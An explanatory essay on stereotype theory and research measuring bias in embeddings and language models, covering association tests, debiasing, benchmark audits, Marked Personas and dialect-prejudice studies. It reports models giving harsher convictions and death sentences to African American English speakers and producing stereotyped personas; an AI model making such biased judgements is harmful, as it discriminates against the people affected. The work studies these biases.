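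Later researchers criticized the measure. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias. The psychological test is designed to detect bias that people may not be willing to admit, but an embedding is made from sentences that people chose to write, including openly racist ones. The resemblance between the two tests is therefore not enough to justify calling the result "implicit".

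### Hall, Bhabha and Collins on stereotyping

Stuart Hall's *Representation & the Media* (1997) describes classification as one of the main ways people give meaning to anything. We know what a chair is partly because it is like a stool and unlike a table. A "type", such as the absent-minded professor, does the same for people by summing up a character in a few easily recognised traits. Hall did not think that sorting people into kinds was wrong in itself.

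Hall's chapter *The Spectacle of the 'Other'*, from the same year, argues that stereotyping reduces people to a few traits and essentialises those traits, treating them as part of the group's nature. A difference that has a history then looks natural and permanent. Stereotyping also "splits" the normal from the abnormal and excludes whatever does not belong. Hall adds that it tends to occur where power is grossly unequal, including the symbolic power to describe other people and have the description accepted. On this account, a slave owner who called enslaved people lazy was not doing the same thing as an enslaved person who called the owner lazy, although an association test would treat the two sentences alike.

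Stereotypes about one group can also contradict each other. Hall discussed the image of Black men as simple children alongside the image of them as sexually threatening, and suggested that the childlike image might cover up the fear in the threatening one. A WEAT would be a poor way to detect this. Suppose a group's names have an average cosine of 0.6 with childlike words and 0.6 with threatening words. Their association score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A group whose names have an average cosine of 0.1 with both sets also scores 0, so the score does not distinguish a group that people describe in two extreme ways from one that they hardly describe in either way. Hall's discussion gives researchers a reason to report the two averages separately, which would solve the problem.

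The postcolonial critic Homi Bhabha made contradiction and repetition central to the theory. *The Other Question* (1983) asks why colonial writers kept repeating what they claimed everybody knew. If the deceitfulness of "Asiatics" needed no proof, one would expect people to mention it less. Bhabha answered that nobody could prove such a claim, so the people who relied on it had to keep repeating it. *The racial stereotype, colonial discourse, fetishism, and racism* describes this as a swing between creating anxiety and containing it. The stereotype alarms people by exaggerating how different the other group is, and reassures them by presenting the group as completely known. Bhabha modelled this on Freud's account of fetishism, in which somebody clings to an object that lets them acknowledge a disturbing fact and deny it at the same time.

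Embeddings are built from repetition, so they are well suited to showing that writers repeated something, not why they did. Writers may repeat stereotypes because they are anxious, but also because stereotypes are quick to write, get a laugh or sell newspapers. If, as Bhabha argues, writers repeat stereotypes out of insecurity, British writing about India should have become more stereotyped when colonial rule was under threat, for instance after the rebellion of 1857. A researcher could check this with dated texts. A positive result would support a link between threat and repetition, but it would be weak evidence for Bhabha's Freudian explanation, since ordinary wartime hostility might have the same effect.

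Patricia Hill Collins was more concerned with what particular images justify. *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) discusses the "mammy", a devoted servant who loves her white employer's children as her own, and the "matriarch", an overbearing mother whom commentators blamed for poverty among Black families. The mammy image made badly paid domestic work look like affection, while blaming poverty on bad mothering drew attention away from wages and schools. The same woman could be seen as a mammy at work and a matriarch at home. Collins called these images "controlling" because of what they helped to justify, which depends on facts about employment and policy that are not in the sentence where an image appears.

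Caliskan and colleagues propose the null hypothesis that a prejudiced decision comes from people unthinkingly reproducing patterns they absorbed with language. Researchers would have to rule this out before giving an institutional explanation. This is a useful warning against assuming that every prejudiced decision is deliberate. But Collins would reply that institutions such as domestic service helped to create those patterns. If so, both explanations can be true, and finding the pattern in language does not make the institutional explanation less likely.

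### Testing both accounts on a compliment

*Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) includes "Asian people are good at math" among its examples of ethnic stereotypes. The stereotype is a convenient test case because it sounds like praise.

A WEAT that compares pleasant and unpleasant words would probably miss this stereotype, or count it in the group's favour, but one that compares mathematical and artistic words could detect it easily. The difference also appears in real data. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found no clear difference between male and female names in their association with positive and negative emotions, although the same embedding linked many occupations to one gender. Cignarella and colleagues explain that the Stereotype Content Model, a psychological theory of mixed stereotypes, places groups on two scales,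 warmth and competence, and that people often see the elderly as warm but not very competent. A researcher could run one association test for each scale. Association tests can therefore measure flattering stereotypes, provided that the researcher knows which attribute words to try.

An association score does not capture the form of a claim. The sentences "The Asian students in this class did well in maths", "Asians are naturally good at maths" and "It is a myth that Asians are good at maths" all put the same words close together. The first describes particular students, the second attributes a fixed nature to a group, and the third denies the stereotype. An embedding trained on any of them would learn much the same association.

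Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, measure something much closer to what Hall described. They use a framework from research on language and stereotyping that distinguishes what one person did on one occasion, what one person is generally like, and what a whole group is generally like. Stereotypes come across most strongly in statements about a whole group. Grammar also matters, since "Women can't drive in the rain" presents women as a single category more than "She is female and can't drive in the rain" does. Görge and colleagues have a language model check each sentence for such features, then combine the answers into a score with weights learned from people's rankings of stereotypes. They leave out irony and negation to keep the judgements as objective as possible, so they might still score the sentence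 about the myth wrongly. But their method shows that researchers can measure whether a sentence "essentialises" without losing most of the word's meaning.

How a stereotype is used in an argument is harder to score. In December 1966 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* praised Chinese Americans for getting ahead without help, and contrasted them with Black Americans, for whom others were then proposing large public programmes. The compliment served as an argument against those programmes. A reader using Collins's approach would find this quickly, because they would start by looking for what the image justifies. Counting how often "Chinese" appears near "hard-working" would miss it, though people could label a sample of articles by the conclusion the compliment supports.

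Hall's account describes well how this stereotype affects individuals, since a student who struggles with maths seems like an exception and one who does well gets little credit for the work. The condition about power fits less easily. Asian-American households have a higher median income than white ones, so there is no gross economic inequality in the usual direction. Hall could answer that the relevant inequality is symbolic and concerns who gets to describe whom. That is plausible, but if the only evidence of symbolic power is the stereotype itself, the claim could never be shown to be false. A better test would look for separate evidence of the inequality, such as who owned, edited and wrote for the magazines in which the stereotype appeared.

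*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) also tests language models separately on positive and negative gender stereotypes, using English posts. Six models, all released by 2024, chose ten times between a stereotypical sentence and its opposite. The score is the distance from an even split, 2|X − 5| / 10, where X is the number of stereotypical choices. The average was 0.200 for positive stereotypes and 0.293 for negative ones. Ten stereotypical choices give the same score as ten counter-stereotypical ones, so Sun describes it as a measure of how concentrated the choices are, not of whether a model endorses the stereotype. Random choices would average 0.246, because ten coin tosses seldom split exactly evenly.

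### One association as a defect and as historical evidence

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender stereotypes from embeddings. Their method resembled Schmidt's, but they took the gender direction from ten pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man", instead of one. They "neutralised" only the words that ought not to have a gender, by subtracting the part of each word's arrow that lies along this direction. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. Crowdworkers judged 19 per cent of the embedding's he–she analogies to be stereotypical before the change and 6 per cent afterwards.

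In the two-dimensional example above, neutralising turns both "programmer" and "nurse" into (15.5, 15.5). All four jobs end up on the same diagonal line, and every association score falls to zero. This works so well only because the example has just one dimension besides gender. In an embedding with 300 dimensions, the procedure changes one direction and leaves 299 others, many of which may still contain traces of gender.

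In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that gender bias survived in word embeddings that had been debiased. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original embedding and used a clustering program to sort the neutralised versions into two groups, without giving it any information about gender. The groups matched the original division for 92.5 per cent of the words. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Another debiasing method, built into the training of the embedding, did only slightly better, with a match of 85.6 per cent. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that these methods mostly hid the bias. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such an embedding to screen job applications, because the screening program could still learn to separate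 "male" words from "female" ones. The evidence concerns only two methods, so it does not show that removing the bias is impossible in principle. The methods would also still satisfy someone who cared only about the distance between "nurse" and "she".

Gonen and Goldberg's result would not have surprised a structural theorist of language. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, as Barthes and the early Hall thought, then a stereotype about nurses must lie in the whole group of words associated with "nurse" rather than in any single relation. Gonen and Goldberg reached this conclusion by experiment and quantified it, which the theory had not done.

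Other researchers have used the same associations as evidence about the past. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) studied separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century in the United States. The gender associations of occupations followed census figures for women's employment. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in the 1910s, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" by the 1990s. Neutralising the embeddings would have removed this evidence.

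In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) used almost the same mathematics as Bolukbasi and colleagues, but treated the associations between words as evidence about culture rather than as defects in the embedding. They subtracted "poor" from "rich" and averaged the result with those from similar pairs to get a direction for affluence. Then they measured where other words fell along it in books from different decades. The signs of social class changed throughout the twentieth century, but the broad dimensions by which people understood class stayed quite stable. Education was the main exception, since it became closely linked to affluence.

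In the lecture *Race: The Floating Signifier*, Hall argued that the meaning of racial difference is never permanent and that people have given skin colour many different meanings over time. The change from "barbaric" to "passive" is a good example. It also makes the idea that stereotypes "fix" difference more precise, because the practice of giving Asian people a common character continued even though the content of the stereotype changed greatly over 80 years. Historians can use the decade-by-decade figures to decide which years to read closely, and close reading can help them tell whether "passive" was an insult, praise or a clinical term.

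Caliskan and colleagues suggested that their test might reveal the implicit associations of historic populations, whom psychologists can no longer question. But an embedding made from books reflects the associations in print, and most people in 1910 published nothing. Linking these associations to what most people thought would require other evidence, such as letters or court records.

Engineers and historians can both use a word's gender association in an embedding without either being wrong, because an engineer can alter one copy of the embedding while a historian keeps another. But Bolukbasi and colleagues assume that the right gender association for "nurse" is zero, whereas a historian has no right value in mind and judges the number by how accurate a record it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that one should change society instead of its embeddings, and replied that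 a system that at least does not amplify bias might help in a small way to reduce it.

### The 2021 audit of stereotype benchmarks

The association test has an advantage over many later tests because its word lists came from published psychological experiments. For benchmarks such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not. A model counts as biased if it assigns higher probability to the stereotypical sentences.

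In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked whether these pairs do what their makers intended. They examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two benchmarks about pronouns and occupations, WinoBias and Winogender, and listed the problems such tests can have. Depending on the benchmark, between 0 and 58 per cent of the tests had none of these problems.

Some of the problems are simple errors. A pair may contain bad grammar or spelling, or differ in several ways at once, so that a preference for one sentence might have nothing to do with the group. Other problems concern the idea of a stereotype. A sentence may only state a fact about a country, or a pair may contrast two groups that nobody normally compares. A benchmark may also treat remarks about a powerful group and a marginalised one as interchangeable, regardless of which group the stereotype harms. The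 crowdworkers' instructions gave them little reason to think about this last problem, which is very close to Hall's point about inequality.

The "anti-stereotype" is a particularly awkward concept. The opposite of "Women are bad drivers" might be "Women are not bad drivers", which denies the generalisation, or "Women are excellent drivers", which replaces it with another. A model that prefers "Women are excellent drivers" still favours a generalisation about all women. Görge and colleagues also point out that such sentences are artificial and unlikely to occur in ordinary conversation, so a model may assign them a low probability merely because people seldom write them.

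A large, consistent preference for stereotypical sentences is still meaningful if the mistakes in a benchmark's items are random, but mistakes that all push in one direction could produce that preference themselves, as they would if stereotypical sentences were usually the more natural ones. Researchers have since produced a corrected version of CrowS-Pairs, and Sun avoided some of the problems by starting from real Reddit posts and asking three native speakers to judge each one. Sun kept a post only if all three agreed about the stereotype, which removed about a third of the 26,020 candidates that reached this stage. This makes the remaining items more reliable, but it may also remove ironic or disputed posts, which cultural critics tend to find most revealing.

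### Association tests on chat and reasoning models

Developers now train models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, and many older benchmarks have become easy. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 per cent of ambiguous questions in BBQ. They also wanted a test for models whose internal numbers are not public, so they turned the association test into an ordinary prompt. The model is given a list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and has to write one of the names after each word.

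Suppose the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. The bias score is the share of Julia's words that are about weddings, plus the share of Ben's words that are about offices, minus 1. The score is 1 if all of Julia's words are about weddings and all of Ben's are about offices, and 0 if the words are evenly mixed. When GPT-4 sorted school subjects between "boy" and "girl", five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were in the humanities and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In an example about race, it put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

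Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found a bias for 19 of them. Larger models tended to be more biased. The models refused none of the word tests, but they refused about 20 per cent of a second set, which asked them to make small decisions by comparing people, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on management. Asking about one person at a time produced much less bias. GPT-4 nearly always agreed that a female student should study science, but when given a man and a woman, it tended to choose the man for science. Similarly, an employer might sincerely say that women can manage people and still choose a man each time.

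A one-point increase in the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But for this analysis the researchers put both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4 had already written its word associations when it made the decision. Some of the relationship may come from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has just written. Bai and colleagues also note that the decisions closely resemble the word test. The word scores correlated with associations in OpenAI's embeddings at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when the researchers averaged the prompts for each stereotype. The older and newer tests therefore overlap but are not interchangeable, and neither is designed for prejudice against a dialect, where the cue is how somebody writes.

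It is unclear what a model is doing when it sorts the words. The instructions do not let it answer "neither", and a person who knew the stereotypes and disliked them might produce the same list by guessing what the experimenter wanted. Bai and colleagues accept that a model with no such associations would be unable to recognise stereotypes. The results are strong evidence that the associations remain available to the model after training, but weaker evidence that the model will use them when nobody asks it to sort people.

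More recent studies conflict on whether a model shows less bias when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word test with and without reasoning, and reports that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found bias in all ten models they tested, strongest for race and socioeconomic status. Reasoning did not significantly reduce it, and higher bias scores predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. The two studies tested different models, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on the model as well as on the stereotype.

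Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, returned to a measure closer to the original reaction times. They told a model either to place men under "career" and women under "family", or to do the reverse, and then gave it one name at a time to classify. The instructions always made the correct answer clear. They counted the tokens (words or fragments of words) the model wrote in its reasoning before answering. In an illustrative example, a model uses 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

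Four of the five models generally used more reasoning tokens for pairings that go against a stereotype, with OpenAI's o3-mini using 53 per cent more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more for pairings that follow the stereotype in all six tests about race or gender, and it often mentioned the psychological test by name. About 85 per cent of o3-mini's refusals came when it had to pair groups against the stereotype, while 84 per cent of Claude's came when it had to follow the stereotype. These models date from early to mid-2025, and the contrast between them suggests that the pattern depends heavily on how a company trains its model, so it may not hold for newer ones.

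The extra tokens partly fit what Hall called naturalising, since the stereotypical pairing takes little reasoning and the other one needs an explanation. But all five models also needed more reasoning to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The token count therefore rises with any departure from a familiar pairing, whether or not that pairing helps to keep one group above another. Lee and Lai also used a topic model to look for an explanation in the text of the reasoning, but the themes it found did not account for the difference in length. They have published the reasoning of the four models that reveal it, so close reading could now show whether the longer passages treat the unfamiliar pairing as a mistake, an offence or just an odd instruction.

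## The unmarked norm and the marked group

An association test treats its two groups as equal opposites, but people rarely talk about them that way. A newspaper might call someone a "woman surgeon" but hardly ever a "man surgeon", and it tends to mention that a novelist is white only when the article is about race. Linguists use the term markedness for this asymmetry, in which speakers treat one member of a pair as the norm and name only the other.

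### From speech sounds to the Orient

Around 1930 the Russian linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy noticed that the two sounds in a pair such as *d* and *t* do not have equal standing. Speakers make a *d* much as they make a *t*, but they also vibrate their vocal cords. In German this difference distinguishes "leiden" (suffer) from "leiten" (lead). It disappears at the end of a word, where only *t* occurs, so "Rad" (wheel) and "Rat" (advice) sound the same. Trubetzkoy called *d* the marked sound, because it has the extra feature, and *t* the unmarked one.

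Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's friend and colleague, extended the idea to grammar and vocabulary. "Lioness" always means a female, but the unmarked word "lion" can mean either a male, as in "the lion and the lioness", or any member of the species, as in "lions hunt at night". He also thought the idea would be important for the study of culture. According to *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to gender and race in 1982, noting that American texts typically mention people's race only if they are not white.

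Simone de Beauvoir had described the same pattern in *The Second Sex* (1949). The French word "homme", like the English "man", can mean either a male or a human being. Beauvoir argued that the sexes are therefore not like two electrical poles, because man is both the positive pole and the neutral term. People define woman, "the Other", by her difference from man, but they don't define man by his difference from her. Beauvoir thought it was common for groups to see outsiders as Other, and noted that travellers soon discover that the people they meet see them the same way. She wanted to explain why this was not mutual between men and women. The line that Bolukbasi and colleagues drew through an embedding from "he" to "she" has the two poles that Beauvoir rejected.

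Edward Said made a similar argument about whole continents, describing the Orient as Europe's contrasting image. A scholar who called the Orient timeless and irrational was also implying that Europe was modern and reasonable, without having to describe Europe. Critics now use "othering" to mean treating a group as fundamentally unlike one's own and defining it by that difference. Said applied his argument to admirers of the Orient too, since writers who praised its spirituality and great age placed it outside the modern world as firmly as those who despised it.

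Praise can therefore mark a group. "She is a brilliant woman engineer" is a compliment, but it marks the engineer by gender. "That engineer is an idiot" is an insult that marks no group. A program that rates how positive a sentence is would score the first high and the second low, so it would be no use for finding markedness.

### How Marked Personas finds the distinguishing words

Cheng and colleagues wanted a test that would detect marking even when every word was friendly. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders to make 15 groups, and collected 15 replies to each of six wordings of the prompt. This gave 90 descriptions, or "personas", per group from each model, and 2,700 in all.

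"Marked Personas" treats White as the unmarked race and man as the unmarked gender, because earlier studies had found that these were the defaults in English text from the web. It notes that other languages and countries might need different choices. To find the words that mark Black women, it compares Black women's personas with White personas and then with men's personas, and keeps only the words that are significantly more common in Black women's personas both times.

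Cheng and colleagues compared word frequencies using a method that the political scientist Burt Monroe and colleagues published in 2008 for comparing the language of political opponents. Comparing raw frequencies would not work well, because a word that occurs once in one set of texts and never in the other has an infinite ratio. The method adds imaginary occurrences of every word to both sets, in proportion to how common the word is in some background text, which here was the rest of the personas. Statisticians call these additions a Dirichlet prior.

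Suppose a word occurs *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words of the first group's personas, and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words of the second group's. It occurs *a* times in a background of *A* words. The difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

Each fraction gives the odds of the word, meaning its occurrences divided by those of all other words. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher divides it by its approximate standard error:

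*z* = δ / √[1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)]

A *z* above 1.96 counts as significant. The counts in the table are invented. Each set of personas has 10,000 words, as does the background.

| Word and comparison | Black women's personas | Other personas | Background | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "resilience", against White personas | 40 | 5 | 10 | 1.21 | 4.10 |
| "resilience", against men's personas | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
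| "lighthouse", against White personas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the odds are 50/19,950 for Black women and 15/19,985 for White personas. Their ratio is 3.34, which has a natural logarithm of 1.21. The standard error is √(1/50 + 1/15), or 0.29, so *z* is 4.10. "Resilience" easily passes this comparison but fails the one with men, so in this example it would not count as a word that marks Black women in particular. In the last row, the prior keeps the log-odds for the single "lighthouse" finite, and the word's *z* is far too low to be significant.

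Swapping the two groups changes only the sign of the result, as with the line from "he" to "she", so neither group is the norm in the arithmetic. A norm enters when the researcher chooses which groups to compare and again when someone interprets the words.

### Flattering words and ordinary men

In the real data, "resilience" passed both comparisons for Black women, along with "strength" and "beautiful". The words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Middle Eastern personas stood out for "religious" and "headscarf", and nonbinary ones for "gender", "identity" and "norms". "Culture" and "heritage" distinguished several of the non-white groups. The words for White personas were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blue", "fair" and "freckles".

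None of the top words was negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, a standard sentiment-rating program gave GPT-4's personas an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's an average of 0.93. Cheng and colleagues object to these compliments because of their history. Critics have linked the image of the endlessly strong Black woman to psychological distress, and praising people for enduring hardship can make the hardship seem normal. Some words looked like deliberate attempts to avoid stereotypes. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Describing women as independent, but not men, suggests that women's independence is surprising. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these word choices came from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but the company had not published enough for them to tell.

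The same pattern appears in short stories the researchers requested. In one, a White man called Jack is "an ordinary man" who saves up and travels the world. In another, a Black woman called Delilah Washington works her way up through a media company despite her colleagues' prejudice, and wins a promotion that usually goes to White men. Delilah's story portrays her more favorably than many that a person might write, but its plot is about her race and gender, while Jack's is about what he wants to do.

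Cheng and colleagues also compared the personas with writing by people from an earlier study, in which Kambhatla and colleagues asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, first as they were and then as if they belonged to the other race. A larger share of the models' words than of the people's came from psychologists' lists of stereotypes, but these lists are a limited measure of stereotyping. The list for Black people includes "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used words from that list more often in White personas than in Black ones. People used a wider range of the listed words, while the models used only the ones that sound positive. Lists of known stereotypes also miss descriptions such as the "gravity-defying halo" of hair that GPT-4 gave one Black woman. Because of these failures, Cheng and colleagues looked for distinguishing words without using a list.

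A more basic difficulty is that every prompt names a group. Whiteness is supposed to be the norm because people leave it unstated, but the prompt "Describe a White man" names it, and GPT-4's distinguishing words for White people include "caucasian" and "privileges". Researchers have tested the default more directly with image models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a study in which Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP, a program that matches pictures with captions, tended to match white and male faces with the label "person" and other faces with labels that mention race or gender. Ghosh and Caliskan asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a person" and got pictures most similar to those of light-skinned Western men. These tests come closer to Jakobson's idea because they show which people a model associates with a word that could mean anyone.

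Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, repeated the test on five models newer than GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They found the same four patterns: resilience for Black personas, heritage for non-white ones, religion for Middle Eastern ones and gender for nonbinary ones. Larger models were not better, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worst. They also found a new pattern in OLMo 2 32B. When a prompt in English asked it to think of a Hispanic person and write that person's self-description, 98.8 per cent of the results were mainly in another language, compared with 0.2 per cent for other groups.

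Lutz and colleagues found fewer marked words when the prompt suggested a group through a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", than when it stated the group. This fits the view that the label itself leads models to produce text about difference. But the models sometimes failed to connect a name with the intended group. Given one surname that is common among Black Americans, a model described a history enthusiast from Paris. Some of the reduction in marked words may therefore have come from these failures.

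### Dialect as a mark that nobody names

The way people speak can reveal their group without anyone mentioning it. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues in Montreal published the matched guise technique, which measures how listeners react to different ways of speaking. Bilingual speakers recorded the same passage in English and in French, and listeners who thought they were hearing different people rated each voice for traits such as intelligence. Because the speaker and the message were the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from the language. Later researchers used the technique outside the laboratory. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a study in which one man telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas he got far fewer appointments when he spoke African American English or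 Chicano English.

African American English is a dialect with its own regular grammar. For example, "They be feeling real" means they usually feel real. The standard variety is unmarked, and many people do not think of it as a dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted Lambert's technique for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, and a second set of unpaired tweets in each variety. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

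An adjective's score for a pair of tweets is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the African American version and 0.002 after the standard one, the score is ln(0.004/0.002) = 0.69. The researchers averaged these scores over all the tweets and several wordings of the sentence. The method uses the probabilities rather than the finished reply, so it can detect a preference even if the model would never write "lazy".

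The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with African Americans and with people who write in African American English. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought typical of various groups. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, the five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

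The associations also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of the speakers of standard English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death for defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7 per cent of the first group to death and 22.8 per cent of the second. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing is unlikely to explain the results.

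Hofmann and colleagues report that these covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experimenters have recorded in people, and closest to those recorded in 1933. The comparison is inexact because the people in the Princeton studies responded to the name of a group, while the models responded to tweets. Nobody knows which adjectives the Princeton students would have picked for the tweets, and people today might also show more negative stereotypes on that task than in a survey. Comparing each model with itself is more convincing, because the same model gave favorable adjectives when the prompt named the group and unfavorable ones when it contained the group's speech. The trial figures combine results for paired and unpaired tweets. The unpaired tweets can differ in topic as well as dialect, although the researchers found similar results for both kinds.

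Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice. Training on people's preferences did not help much either. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans far more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they recognise it, and that nobody had trained the models to treat the two dialects equally.

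*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini wrote in the dialect, their text was likely to reflect stereotypes of African Americans, but in an extremely positive tone.

Two studies from 2026 confirm the main finding on newer models but complicate the other findings. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The African American English versions got worse ratings, and the gap grew when the model saw both versions at once. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that direct comparison had a similar effect on gender bias. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants against each other might therefore get more biased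 results than one who uses it to score them separately. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it saw them in pairs.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that the bias increased when they told the model which dialect it was reading, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. Developers have trained models to speak well of the group, but probably not of the way of writing.

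African American English differs from standard American English both in the race people associate with it and in its prestige. To separate race from prestige, Abdullah and Orji added two Nigerian varieties, whose speakers share a nationality and are mostly Black. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and offices, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Abdullah and Orji put 260 sentences in all four varieties into prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and tested ten open-weight models.

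All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin generally did worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the speaker was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. This suggests that "marked" is too simple a label, since a variety can be both prestigious and foreign. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and only two native speakers checked them, so part of the result may reflect how a model imitates Nigerian writing.

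### Groups as outsiders describe them

Cheng and colleagues showed that models describe marked groups differently from white men. This does not show that the descriptions are wrong, because Black Americans may well mention their heritage more often than white Americans do. Checking this requires asking the people concerned. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, recruited 3,200 people in the United States with 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. Some answered questions as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, such as a white person writing as a Black person. The researchers then gave the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models in 2023, telling each model to answer from the perspective of someone with a given identity.

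They collected 100 answers per group from each source and used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of insiders or outsiders. One measure turned each answer into a list of numbers, as an embedding does for words, and found the nearest human answer of each kind. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what it is like to have a particular identity in America today. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might think of that detail, but a blind person asked about immigration policy has little reason to mention it.

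Wang and colleagues attribute this to how web text records identity. People seldom state their race or disability when they write, so a model has little evidence about which texts come from which group. Text containing a phrase such as "a blind person" is often about blind people, and a sighted person may have written it. If this explanation is right, a name should work better than a label in a prompt, because names appear next to what people write. Prompts with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though there were exceptions.

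The most consistent result concerned white people, for whom the models were closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Markedness can explain why misportrayal is not limited to marginalised groups. White people rarely mention being white, so much of the text that uses the label comes from people for whom whiteness is not the norm. The effect was much weaker for political questions, appearing in 15 of 48 comparisons, perhaps because white Americans write a great deal about politics without describing themselves.

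The models also portrayed groups as too uniform. On questions with five possible positions, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Many of the models' answers about being nonbinary concerned people who ignore one's pronouns, whereas nonbinary participants pointed out that they do not all use the same pronouns. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output did not help, because its answers became nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

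An outsider's view can also distort a real person's words. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black neighbourhoods with few good experiences of white people, which a model summarised as a "hatred for white people". The model had the whole interview, so the error was one of interpretation. It turned an account of where the interviewee had lived into a feeling towards white people, who hardly appeared in that account.

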